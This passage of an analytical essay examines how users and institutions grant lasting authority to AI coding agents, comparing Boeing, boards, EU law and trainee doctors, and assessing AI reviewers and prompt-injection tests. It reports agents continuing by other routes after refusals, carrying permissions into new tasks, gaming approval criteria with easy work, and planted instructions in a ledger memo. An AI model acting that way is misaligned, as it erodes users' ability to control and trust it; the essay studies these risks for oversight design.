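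Germany wrote this into a statute the same year. Unless parliament passes a law approving the proposal, the German representative must vote against it and may not abstain, since an abstention could let it pass. Germany therefore refuses if parliament does nothing. The statute cannot guarantee that members of parliament read the proposal.

Courts can also directly refuse requests for more authority. In 1996 the European Court of Justice advised that the Community could not use Article 235 to join the European Convention on Human Rights, because the article could not widen the Community's powers beyond the general framework of the treaty. The Court, which neither proposed nor approved measures under the article, thus made the final decision on what "necessary" could cover.

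Votes are a poor measure of how often governments refuse, because the Commission can withdraw a proposal that is likely to fail. In 2012 it used Article 352 to propose a regulation on the right to strike. Twelve chambers of national parliaments objected, and the Commission withdrew the proposal before the Council voted. Taking back a power that the EU has already used is harder than refusing it, because repealing a measure adopted under Article 352 also requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of every government.

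### Trainee doctors

Hospitals expand a trainee's authority in explicit steps. In a widely used scheme by the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate, a trainee at first only observes an activity. She then performs it with a supervisor in the room, later with a supervisor who can come quickly, and then without supervision, before finally supervising others. The levels apply to each activity separately, so a trainee may admit patients alone but still need a supervisor in the room when she inserts a chest drain.

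Medical educators also distinguish two kinds of decision, much like exceptions and standing permissions. In an ad hoc decision, the supervisor on duty lets a trainee do a task alone on one occasion, for one patient. In a summative decision, the training programme certifies that the trainee may do the task without supervision from then on. American programmes have a faculty committee that reviews each trainee's record and advises the programme's director, so the lasting decision doesn't depend on a single supervisor.

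The proposal to give a trainee more authority does not always come from the trainee. She may ask to do a procedure alone, but a supervisor may also suggest it, and under the programme's timetable she is expected to be ready by a certain year. Trainees who request their own assessments can influence who judges them and which cases the committee hears about, since a sensible trainee will ask for an assessment after a procedure that went well.

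Supervisors can observe the work directly. The FAA could not do this with much of Boeing's engineering, and directors rarely do it. But supervisors do not always observe well. Noel and colleagues (1992) showed about 200 doctors at American teaching hospitals a video of a trainee examining a patient, with deliberate errors. Doctors who used an open-ended form recorded only about a third of the important points. Those who used a structured form recorded roughly twice as many, but the doctors still disagreed widely about how good the trainee was overall.

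A supervisor who notices poor work may still pass the trainee. For *Failure to Fail* (2005), Dudek, Marks and Regehr interviewed 21 clinical supervisors in Canada, who generally felt able to recognise a trainee who was performing badly. The supervisors said it was hard to report this formally because they had not kept enough notes or did not know what to write down, expected the trainee to appeal, and saw little help available for a trainee who failed.

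Interviews with 21 people can't show how many unprepared trainees pass, but they suggest that leniency has little to do with the automation bias that the medical experiments measured. These supervisors had formed their own view and, as far as they could tell, it was right. They were more like the Polish employment advisers, who could recognise a wrong classification and still had reasons not to change it.

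Supervisors find it much easier to refuse a trainee informally. A supervisor with doubts can stay in the room, and nobody has to write a report or hear an appeal. She can withdraw an ad hoc permission just as easily at the next procedure. Reversing a summative decision is serious for the trainee and tends to require the same documentation that supervisors say they lack.

### What the cases have in common

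| | Boeing | Company boards | EU, Article 352 | Trainee doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who proposes | unclear for the design plans; FAA staff in 2023 | the chief executive | the Commission | the trainee, a supervisor or the timetable |
| Who grants | the FAA | the directors | every government, with the European Parliament's consent | the supervisor for one case, the programme for good |
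| What the approver knows independently | little about the design, more about finished aircraft | mostly what management reports | a good deal | whatever she takes the time to watch |
| How often she refuses | kept 12 of 91 design plans in the end | 2.5% of decisions, fully or partly | seldom by a vote | seldom in writing |
| Whether she takes authority back | yes, after crashes and production faults | by replacing the executive | with difficulty | easily for one case, reluctantly for good |

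The refusal rates in the table are not comparable with one another, or with the share of prompts that Claude Code's users reject, because in some of these settings people may drop bad requests before the formal decision. A board discusses a proposal before voting, and the Commission can withdraw one that governments dislike. The surveillance court's staff warned the government before it filed a final application. A coding agent's user typically first sees a request when she has to answer it, so if she approved as often as these boards do, there would be less reason to assume that someone had already removed the bad requests.

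In all four cases the approvers also had their own reasons to say yes. The inspector general found that engineers in the FAA's oversight office worked in a culture driven by certification schedules. Governments gained powers along with the Commission, directors avoided a quarrel, and supervisors avoided an appeal. Ignorance was a large part of the problem with MCAS, so more information would have helped the FAA. But ignorance explains very little about Article 235, and more information would have left the European outcome much the same.

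The most useful similarity may be that the proposers decide what needs approval. None of them could grant itself the authority it wanted, but each could reduce the approver's role without asking for new authority, by treating a matter as one that did not need approval. Boeing decided which changes to call significant, and the chief executive presented the choice of a partner as an update. A trainee working at night decides whether a patient's condition is worrying enough to wake the supervisor.

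Deciding which of one's own actions need approval is a weaker form of the power to define one's own powers, and it is easy to miss because no request appears in the record. Codex's sandbox limits this power better than the arrangements around Boeing, because it blocks `git push` whether or not the model thinks the command is important. This protection doesn't apply to commands covered by a saved rule. It is also absent if an agent is only told to ask before doing anything consequential, because the agent then has to decide what is consequential, as Boeing did.

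### What depends on human proposers

Some of these failures happened because the proposers were people with careers. The chief executive who spoke of no confidence was in effect threatening a crisis at the top of the company, and the directors gave way over a budget they thought too large. A coding agent can't resign, though it could apply similar pressure by warning that the whole task will fail without the permission. A user who ignores that warning risks only the task itself.

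The pressure on Boeing's unit also worked through employment, because the people checking the aircraft depended for their jobs on the company that wanted to deliver them. The problem came to light partly because 39% of Boeing's representatives said in a survey that they had felt the pressure. An AI agent that reviews another agent has no salary to lose, but its developer may still prefer fewer interruptions and could build that preference into the reviewer through training or instructions. That preference would be harder to find than pressure that employees can report.

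Medical supervisors are lenient partly because a failing report can damage a trainee's career and the trainee can appeal. Users who refuse a coding agent's request don't damage anyone's career or have to face a colleague they turned down. This is an advantage of having machines make the requests, and it suggests that the evidence on failing trainees overstates how reluctant users will be to refuse an agent. Users still have other reasons to approve, such as an unfinished job.

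Liability can discourage people from asking for more authority too early. A doctor who asks to operate alone before she is ready risks harming a patient and losing her licence. In 2021 the FAA assessed $5.4 million in penalties against Boeing for failing to meet the terms of an earlier settlement, and Boeing paid another $1.2 million to settle cases that included pressure on its delegated unit. These sums are small for Boeing, but an agent has no money or licence to lose, so any restraint of this kind has to come from its developer or from the user who saved the rule.

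Human institutions also give authority to a particular person or organisation. When a hospital lets one trainee insert chest drains alone, the next trainee still starts at the first level, and a new chief executive has to earn the board's trust herself. The FAA let Boeing issue certificates again after watching its inspectors for most of a year. A new model, however, inherits the saved rule for `git push` without a period of supervision.

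## Why granted authority tends to accumulate

A saved rule that allows `git push` can stay in effect after the job that prompted it has ended and the model that proposed it has been replaced. As a user adds more such rules, an agent may end up with more authority than she would have granted all at once, even if each approval was reasonable when she gave it.

Granted authority tends to accumulate partly because permissions combine. An agent that may run `git commit` can record changes on the user's own computer, which is harmless by itself. Permission to run `git push` is also fairly safe if the user records all the changes herself. But an agent with both permissions can write, record and publish code that nobody has read. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more pairs, but the prompt for the eleventh describes only that permission.

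Accumulation also requires people to grant permissions more readily than they remove them. Let a be the chance per month that an approver grants a bad permission the system lacks, and c the chance per month that she removes it once the system has it. In the long run, the system has the permission for this share of the time:

a/(a + c)

Suppose she receives the request every month and refuses it 90% of the time, so a is 0.1. If she also reviews existing permissions every month and removes bad ones 90% of the time, c is 0.9 and the system has the requested permission 10% of the time. If she reviews them about once a year, c falls to 0.075 and the system has it 57% of the time. If she never reviews them, the system eventually gets the permission and keeps it, even though her judgment is equally good in all three cases.

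### What users have already granted

Users of Claude Code grant it more autonomy as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, from when it starts until it stops.)

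The users in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who were disappointed with Claude early on had probably left before reaching that point, so some of the increase may reflect which users stayed rather than changes in anyone's habits. Claude Code also asked before each action by default at the time, so most new users started out granting it little authority and had much more room to increase that authority than to reduce it.

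Saved permission rules remain in force after a session ends. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as `python` or `node`, which it considers practically equivalent. If these are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule effectively allowed any shell command. If they are percentages of the people who wrote rules, about a quarter of active users did. Anthropic puts the growth at roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

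Users created these rules by hand, so the figures show that standing permissions are growing but not that Claude's proposals caused the growth. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

The security company UpGuard (2026) examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public projects on GitHub. Of these, 24.5% allowed `git commit` and 19.7% allowed every `git push`. Only 1.1% contained a rule that forbade anything. Developers usually keep these files private, so the ones who published them may be less careful than most. The 1.1% figure also doesn't measure how often people take permissions back, because deleting a permission leaves no trace in the file.

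### Requests that come back

Suppose an approver refuses a bad request 90% of the time. If the system submits it seven times and her judgements are independent, the chance that she approves it at least once is:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

A single approval is enough to grant the authority, because saving the rule stops the prompts, whereas a refusal applies only to the current prompt. But resubmission also lets her approve good requests that she refused by mistake. The table assumes she refuses 10% of good requests each time. The last column again uses the formula from the off-switch example, where perfect judgment is worth 7 and approving everything is worth 1.

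| Times submitted | Bad requests approved in the end | Good requests never approved | Discrimination | Value of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 0.80 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 52% | almost none | 0.48 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 88% | almost none | 0.12 | 1.7 |

Letting the system ask twice is slightly better than letting it ask once. By the twentieth attempt, a careful approver does little better than one who approves everything.

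Real judgements are unlikely to be independent. An approver who has understood what is wrong with a rule will probably refuse it again, which would keep the chance of her ever approving it near 10%, however many times it was submitted. Fatigue raises that chance. If her refusal rate started at 90% and fell by five percentage points with each submission, there would be an 87% chance that she approved the request at least once in seven submissions. Anthropic's testers did block fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but each saw only one such command, so their results don't show how people respond to the same request a second time.

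Granted authority can accumulate even if the agent is not persistent. According to UpGuard, Claude Code offers to save a rule when a user repeatedly allows similar actions. A user who sees this offer with every push and declines it 99% of the time has about an even chance of having accepted it by the 70th push.

An agent can also look for another way to do what the user refused. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to try another way, but refusing a command doesn't show whether the user objected to that command or to the whole approach. A bad approach may therefore get another chance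 of approval with each new command.

### Permissions that are too broad go unnoticed

If a permission is too narrow, work stops and somebody complains. If it is too broad, work continues as usual.

System administrators had this problem before AI agents did. When a company's software wrongly denies an employee access to a file, an administrator must change the settings. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that 38.1% of the cases it studied introduced security misconfigurations. Many came from trial and error by administrators who had misunderstood why access was denied. Granting too much access still solves the employee's problem. *Multiview*, which describes a tool for finding narrower fixes, warns that people may notice the excess only after somebody exploits it.

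Programmers show a similar pattern when they check an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it passed the automatic checks despite a defect, and sometimes it visibly failed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. They were judging single pieces of work, and a saved rule that is too broad is probably harder to notice, because nothing goes wrong until the agent uses the extra authority.

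Visible failures can make people more careful again. One of 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The FAA withdrew authority from Boeing after crashes and production faults. If people take authority back mainly after visible failures, dangerous permissions that are unused will stay in place.

Authority can also spread without a request. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) identifies 44 reported incidents in which permission for one purpose gradually extended to others. In 28 of them, agents working with more autonomy carried earlier access or authority into later activities. Because nobody requested these expansions, no approver had a chance to refuse them. Reported incidents cannot show how common the problem is, but they suggest that counting approvals will underestimate how much authority has grown.

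Researchers have studied how to grant permissions much more than how to end them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 72 dealt with authority. These works offered ways to grant and check permissions but almost no ways to revoke them or let them expire.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking users to renew permissions too often leads to fatigue and to broad grants that are saved for future requests. If a company made every rule lapse after a day, its users might try to avoid the prompts by writing rules that allow any `python` command.

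### What a clean record supports

Users may also grant an agent more authority because it has done well so far. This is often sensible, but a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems.

Surgeons face the same question when an operation has not yet caused a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule for it. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. The rule comes from finding the failure rate p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

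(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A user who has seen 300 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 runs is 63%. This hardly matters if a failure means a badly formatted file, but it matters a lot if a failure deletes a customer database. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The 1% is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the record with whatever else one knows. Without other knowledge, the estimate depends on a fairly arbitrary starting assumption. Two common choices give expected failure rates of 0.33% and 0.17% after 300 clean runs. A user who knows that similar agents rarely fail at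 a task can reasonably assume a failure rate below 1%.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. If users notice only half of all failures, 300 apparently clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

A bigger problem is that an agent's record under narrow authority is weak evidence of how it would behave under wide authority. If all 300 runs used `git push origin main`, there were no trials of `git push --force`, so the rule of 3/n can't bound its failure rate. The sandbox may also have prevented failures. An agent that tried to delete the wrong folder and was blocked would have done no damage, so its record would look clean unless somebody counted blocked attempts. If someone then removed the block because the record was clean, the next such attempt could delete the folder.

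Changing an agent's model can make the evidence for its authority out of date. Under Shajari's scheme, an agent that changes can keep only the parts of its authority supported by evidence that still applies. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) similarly lets authority shrink freely but grow only when specified evidence supports it, and never above a fixed ceiling.

### Approvers who lose practice

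The approver may also become less skilled. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how an operator whose routine work is taken over by a machine loses the practice she would need to step in when it fails. She becomes less prepared for difficult cases as they become a larger part of her job.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that users who delegate more work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, and so become less able to judge what they approve. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further. This is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites concerns AI use in general,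 not people who grant authority.

The closest measurement of lost skill comes from a study of colonoscopies, discussed in Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). It covered several hospitals that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without the AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences in effort or patients could explain part of the drop.

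Gan and Gan also show mathematically how a better automatic checker can leave people less able to take over when it fails. While the checker works well, people's skill prevents fewer errors, so an organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their numerical example, the best checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is working. But the organisation stops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5% of errors. With the weakest checker, they would have caught 75%. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, so the result does not depend on complacency.

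Claude Code's auto mode works similarly. An automatic reviewer handles routine actions, but after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, the user has to approve actions manually. The user therefore resumes reviewing when something may be wrong, and with little recent practice.

To judge an agent's authority, a user needs knowledge that she can lose, or never acquire, if the agent writes all her commands. In UpGuard's sample, 29% of files allowed every use of `find`, which searches for files but also has an option to run any other command on the files it finds. UpGuard suspects that many users didn't realise this. A user who writes `find` commands herself is more likely to know about the option than one who only approves them.

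Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Someone who reviews agents' work every day may get worse at writing code but better at noticing when an agent is going wrong.

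### Earned trust or habit

Anthropic interprets its February figures in this more hopeful way, arguing that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch Claude work, stepping in when necessary. If these users are still paying attention, approvals should fall and interruptions should rise, and both happened.

The rise in interruptions is suggestive but has other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. These interruptions show that people were watching the work, but not necessarily for misuse of authority. An interruption may also come too late, since a command such as `git push` can finish before anyone has read it.

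Other evidence suggests that people choose carefully what to hand over. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 people used a general-purpose agent. They gave it wide autonomy to retrieve files and compare information, but nearly all wanted to confirm before it sent an email. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners about permissions, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root access, which gives full control of a computer. These answers count against indiscriminate growth, but a user can sincerely refuse an agent access to sensitive files and still save a rule that allows `python`, which may let the agent read them.

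The same survey also supports the less hopeful interpretation, since 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Another finding fits both interpretations, because the 31.8% who paid less attention after an agent had worked reliably several times could be responding sensibly to evidence or starting to form a habit.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, instead of comparing new users with experienced ones. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's history to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviewers' reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over several months, so general leniency does not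 explain the rise.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, growing workload, and habit. They favour habit under a growing workload, mainly because reviewers wrote less as they approved more. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write, so better code would also produce fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Their evidence is also about individual code changes, not lasting permissions.

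Even if habit explains much of the growth, more authority may not lead to more harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to these modes, and the flagged sessions may not be typical. But the comparison suggests that an agent can do less damage with less human approval if an automatic check replaces that approval.

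Better data could separate earned trust from habit:

| What to measure | Result expected from earned trust and monitoring | Result expected from habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bad requests planted among the same users' prompts, months apart | users catch at least as many later on | users catch fewer |
| timing of interruptions | they cluster around risky actions and come in time | they have little connection with risk |
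| what happened before a user saved a rule | many successful uses of that command | a run of prompts or an urgent job |
| rules after a failure or a change of model | users narrow or delete some | nearly all remain |
| permissions that nobody has used for months | users remove them | they remain |

The planted requests would be the most informative, especially if some were for lasting permissions. They would also need to be paired with a measure of the agent's performance, since a user who checks less because the agent has improved may be acting sensibly. To find out whether lost skill contributes, Gan and Gan propose comparing records of people's work with repeated tests of how well they detect errors unaided.

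Rule deletions would be easier to study because researchers would need only dated copies of settings files, not an experiment. Anthropic's published figures show how many users have added rules, but not how many have removed any.

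## Ways to keep the approval a real decision

If habit explains even part of the growth in agents' authority, asking approvers to be more careful will probably not achieve much. A better procedure might achieve more, and one request is enough to compare the options.

The finance agent in Silverlock's example compares a settlement report with two ledgers every night but cannot change either ledger. Suppose a company lets a similar agent draft corrections, such as a missing bank fee, and an accountant approves each one before the accounting software posts it. After three months, the agent asks the finance director to let it post corrections of up to 500 euros without review.

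The permission could cover far more money than the 500-euro figure suggests. If the agent drafts 30 such corrections a night, averaging 120 euros each, the permission would cover 7,500 corrections worth 900,000 euros over 250 working nights.

No published experiment seems to have tested any of the following measures on a request for lasting authority, though most have been tested in other settings.

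| Measure | What the director would do | Nearest test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| criteria written in advance | require 600 rechecked corrections without an error | hiring decisions in a laboratory |
| evidence from someone else | have an internal auditor choose and recheck the sample | pollution audits of factories |
| narrower counter-offer | allow bank fees only, up to 100 euros each and 1,000 a night | phone permissions, in part |
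| written case against | ask a colleague to argue for refusal | debates between AI models about a story |
| expiry and automatic contraction | end the permission after 90 days, or sooner if errors appear | hospital catheters; simulated trading |
| limit on resubmission | refuse to hear the request again without new evidence | none |
| second approver | have the head of audit decide separately | flight simulators; single commands |
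| planted bad requests | mix flawed requests in with real ones | airport screening; single commands |

### Preparing the decision

Before the agent asks for anything, the director could write down what would persuade her. By the rule of three, 600 corrections without an error put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.5%, or roughly 38 wrong corrections a year. Even at 500 euros each, these would cost about 19,000 euros. She can weigh that against the 250 hours a year the accountant spends at two minutes per correction.

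An approver without a criterion of her own may settle on one that the agent happens to meet. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) found that people choosing a police chief gave more weight to whichever qualifications the male candidate had. The bias disappeared when participants committed to criteria before seeing the candidates.

An agent could still satisfy the director's criterion by drafting only easy corrections until the sample was complete. Her criterion also covers only the direct cost of errors, but a series of small corrections can hide a theft much larger than 500 euros.

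The source of the evidence also matters. The agent could truthfully report that the accountant approved 99% of its drafts, but if the accountant approved them as a formality, that figure is no reason to stop requiring approval. An internal auditor could instead pick corrections at random and work out each one from the bank records before looking at the agent's version.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this could make a large difference. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that auditors whom factories had chosen and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The reform changed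 several things at once, so the experiment does not show which mattered most.

For AI agents, Silverlock's independent log would record whether each action read, created, changed or deleted data. It could show that an agent had changed a ledger entry, but somebody would still have to check whether the change was right.

With that evidence, the director might offer the agent narrower authority, letting it post only bank fees of up to 100 euros each and no more than 1,000 euros a night. That would lower the most it could post in a year to 250,000 euros. The nightly total matters because an agent with only a limit per correction could split a 900-euro correction into nine parts.

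The main danger is that the agent's figure influences the director's. *First Offers as Anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) found that whichever side named a price first in a negotiation tended to get a better result. The advantage disappeared when the other side concentrated on its own target, so the director should choose her figure before reading the agent's.

The director could also ask someone to write the case against the request. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they couldn't read, while two AI models that could read it argued for different answers. The people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The director is in a similar position because the agent knows the ledgers better than she does. But she would be judging a forecast, which can't be checked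 against a text the way the answers in the study could.

A good case against this request would include the fact that outsiders write some of the text the agent reads. Silverlock describes a ledger memo with planted instructions to send the full account history to an outside support desk. There, the software blocks the attempt because it removed access to the support desk when the agent received the settlement report. But if a memo led an agent with the new permission to post a false correction of 499 euros, the software would treat it as an ordinary correction within the limit.

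Assigning someone to argue against a proposal can easily become another formality. Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that someone playing a dissenter stimulated less original thinking in a group than someone who really disagreed. An auditor who will have to investigate any false corrections may therefore be a better choice than someone picked because they are available.

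### Ending a permission and making a refusal last

An expiry date makes the director decide again, but its value depends on how strictly she treats renewals. Suppose the decision comes up every 90 days and she approves a bad new request 10% of the time. If she is equally strict about renewals, the agent will have the bad permission 10% of the time in the long run. If she approves 95% of renewals, the agent will have it 67% of the time. This figure comes from the formula a/(a + c), where a is the chance that she approves a new request (0.1) and c is the chance that she refuses a renewal (0.05).

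Hospitals have tested something similar on urinary catheters, which often stay in longer than patients need them. *Reminder Systems to Reduce Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections* (Meddings et al., 2010) combined studies of reminders and of stop orders, which make removal the default. Infections fell by 52%. The example of the US Congress is less encouraging. In 2006 it made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance provisions in the USA PATRIOT Act that had an expiry date.

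The director doesn't have to wait for the expiry date if the software can reduce the agent's authority automatically. The software could require review again whenever the agent's model changes, or when a monthly recheck finds more than one error in 100 corrections. It should also require review again if nobody does the recheck, since errors would then go unnoticed.

Shajari addresses the problem of actions that are still pending when an agent loses permission to take them. Suppose the agent drafts a correction at midnight, the software withdraws the agent's permission at one o'clock, and the correction is still waiting to post at six. In the software Shajari tested in simulated trading, each state of authority has a number, and the enforcement point rejects any action with an outdated number.

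A refusal may not last either, since the agent can repeat its request and needs only one approval. The director could require new evidence before considering a request again. She should also see her earlier refusals, much as US law requires the government to tell the surveillance court about previous applications involving the same target. The agent could get around the evidence rule by changing the request slightly, such as asking for 450 euros or for one ledger at a time, so a person would have to judge whether a request is really new.

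### Adding approvers and testing them

A second approver helps if the two people judge independently. Suppose one director refuses 60% of bad requests and 10% of good ones. The off-switch formula gives a value of 3.9 for asking her. If a second person with the same error rates must also approve, only 16% of bad requests pass and the value rises to 4.7, even though the pair refuses 19% of good requests.

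But the director and the head of audit may each read less carefully because the other is also reading. If each catches only 35% of bad requests, the value falls to 3.1, which is worse than with one careful director. The flight-simulator crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals, which suggests that this risk is real. The head of audit should at least decide before seeing the director's answer.

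Planting bad requests among the real ones would show how well reviewers catch them. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether she caught them. This tests screeners and also makes threats seem less rare, which helps because people tend to overlook rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

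In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern among 125 screeners. After a session with many threats and immediate feedback, the screeners also caught more when threats became rare again. Laboratory researchers attribute the effect mainly to a greater readiness to report threats rather than a better ability to see them. Planted requests might likewise make the director refuse more requests, both good and bad.

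The company could easily plant wrong corrections among the 30 that the accountant sees each night, provided the software discarded any that she approved. Testing the director this way would be harder because requests for authority are much rarer. Ten planted requests might outnumber the real ones she gets in a year, and if she refused 8 of them, her true refusal rate for such requests could still be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The company could instead give her a batch of old and invented requests to judge in one sitting, though this would measure her skill and not her attention on an ordinary afternoon.

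### Handing the review to another AI

The director could also refuse the request and have a second AI review each small correction instead of the accountant. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review work roughly like this. The table draws on Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it checks | shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits outside the project | requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
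| What it sees | the user's messages and the agent's actions | these, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| When it stops the agent | after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session; the user then approves actions by hand | after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews; the current turn ends |
| What it leaves in place | narrow saved rules, which let commands skip the check | the sandbox's limits, and rules that already allow a command |

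The last row matters for the ledger because, if the director saved a rule for corrections of up to 500 euros, those corrections would probably never reach an AI reviewer of either kind. OpenAI warns that broad rules often remove the boundary that Auto-review is supposed to protect.

Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the reviewer so the agent can't argue its case. When the reviewer was shown those messages and the results of the agent's actions, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's messages but not its private reasoning. Neither company has published a comparison of the two approaches in the same product.

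In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped what users wanted and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Its discrimination was therefore about 0.83. With only 52 cases, though, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox and refused 90.3% of invented cases of overstepping. If all the real requests were good, its discrimination was about 0.89. The tests are too different to rank the two products, but both figures are far above the 0.34 for nurses and physicians judging a language model's recommendations.

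Anthropic examined the misses and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but mistakenly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The finance director could have the same problem if somebody had once told the agent to "sort out the bank fees".

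Both reviewers look for harm and consent but don't check whether the work is correct. A mistaken correction of 80 euros is neither destructive nor unauthorised, so the ledger would need a reviewer that could consult the bank records.

AI reviewers are much easier to test with planted requests than people are. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety problems, insert attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks came from a set Anthropic never saw, so the improvement did not come only from learning the examples.

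Anthropic commissioned another test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. Against Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded. These results are weak evidence of which reviewer is better, because only 0.09% of attacks on Claude succeeded with no reviewer. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of attacks on Codex succeeded, so its reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version.

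### What the production figures show

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use, which produced the earlier figures of 2.4% and 6.3%. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. The percentages are the shares of these sessions with unrequested harm of severity 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval did worse at every level of severity.

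These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the software flags. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions in every 100,000. If the software flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. The share of all sessions that were harmful would show whether one mode is safer, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

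Saved rules may also explain some of the harm in "manually approved" sessions. In manual mode, a user's broad rule for `python` lets commands run without a prompt, whereas auto mode ignores such rules. Nobody may have reviewed some of the harmful actions. If so, the comparison is evidence against broad standing permissions at least as much as against inattentive users.

The comparison is still consistent with the controlled experiment in which people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer did. Given both, auto mode is probably safer than the way most people use prompts. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

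### Whether an AI reviewer is somebody else

Trębacz and colleagues argue for separating the roles because the reviewer, unlike the main agent, only has to decide whether an action should run. The reviewer doesn't benefit from a finished task and doesn't tire, and the agent can't edit the reviewer's instructions. On this view, the agent still can't approve its own request, and the reviewer is a better approver than the one it replaces.

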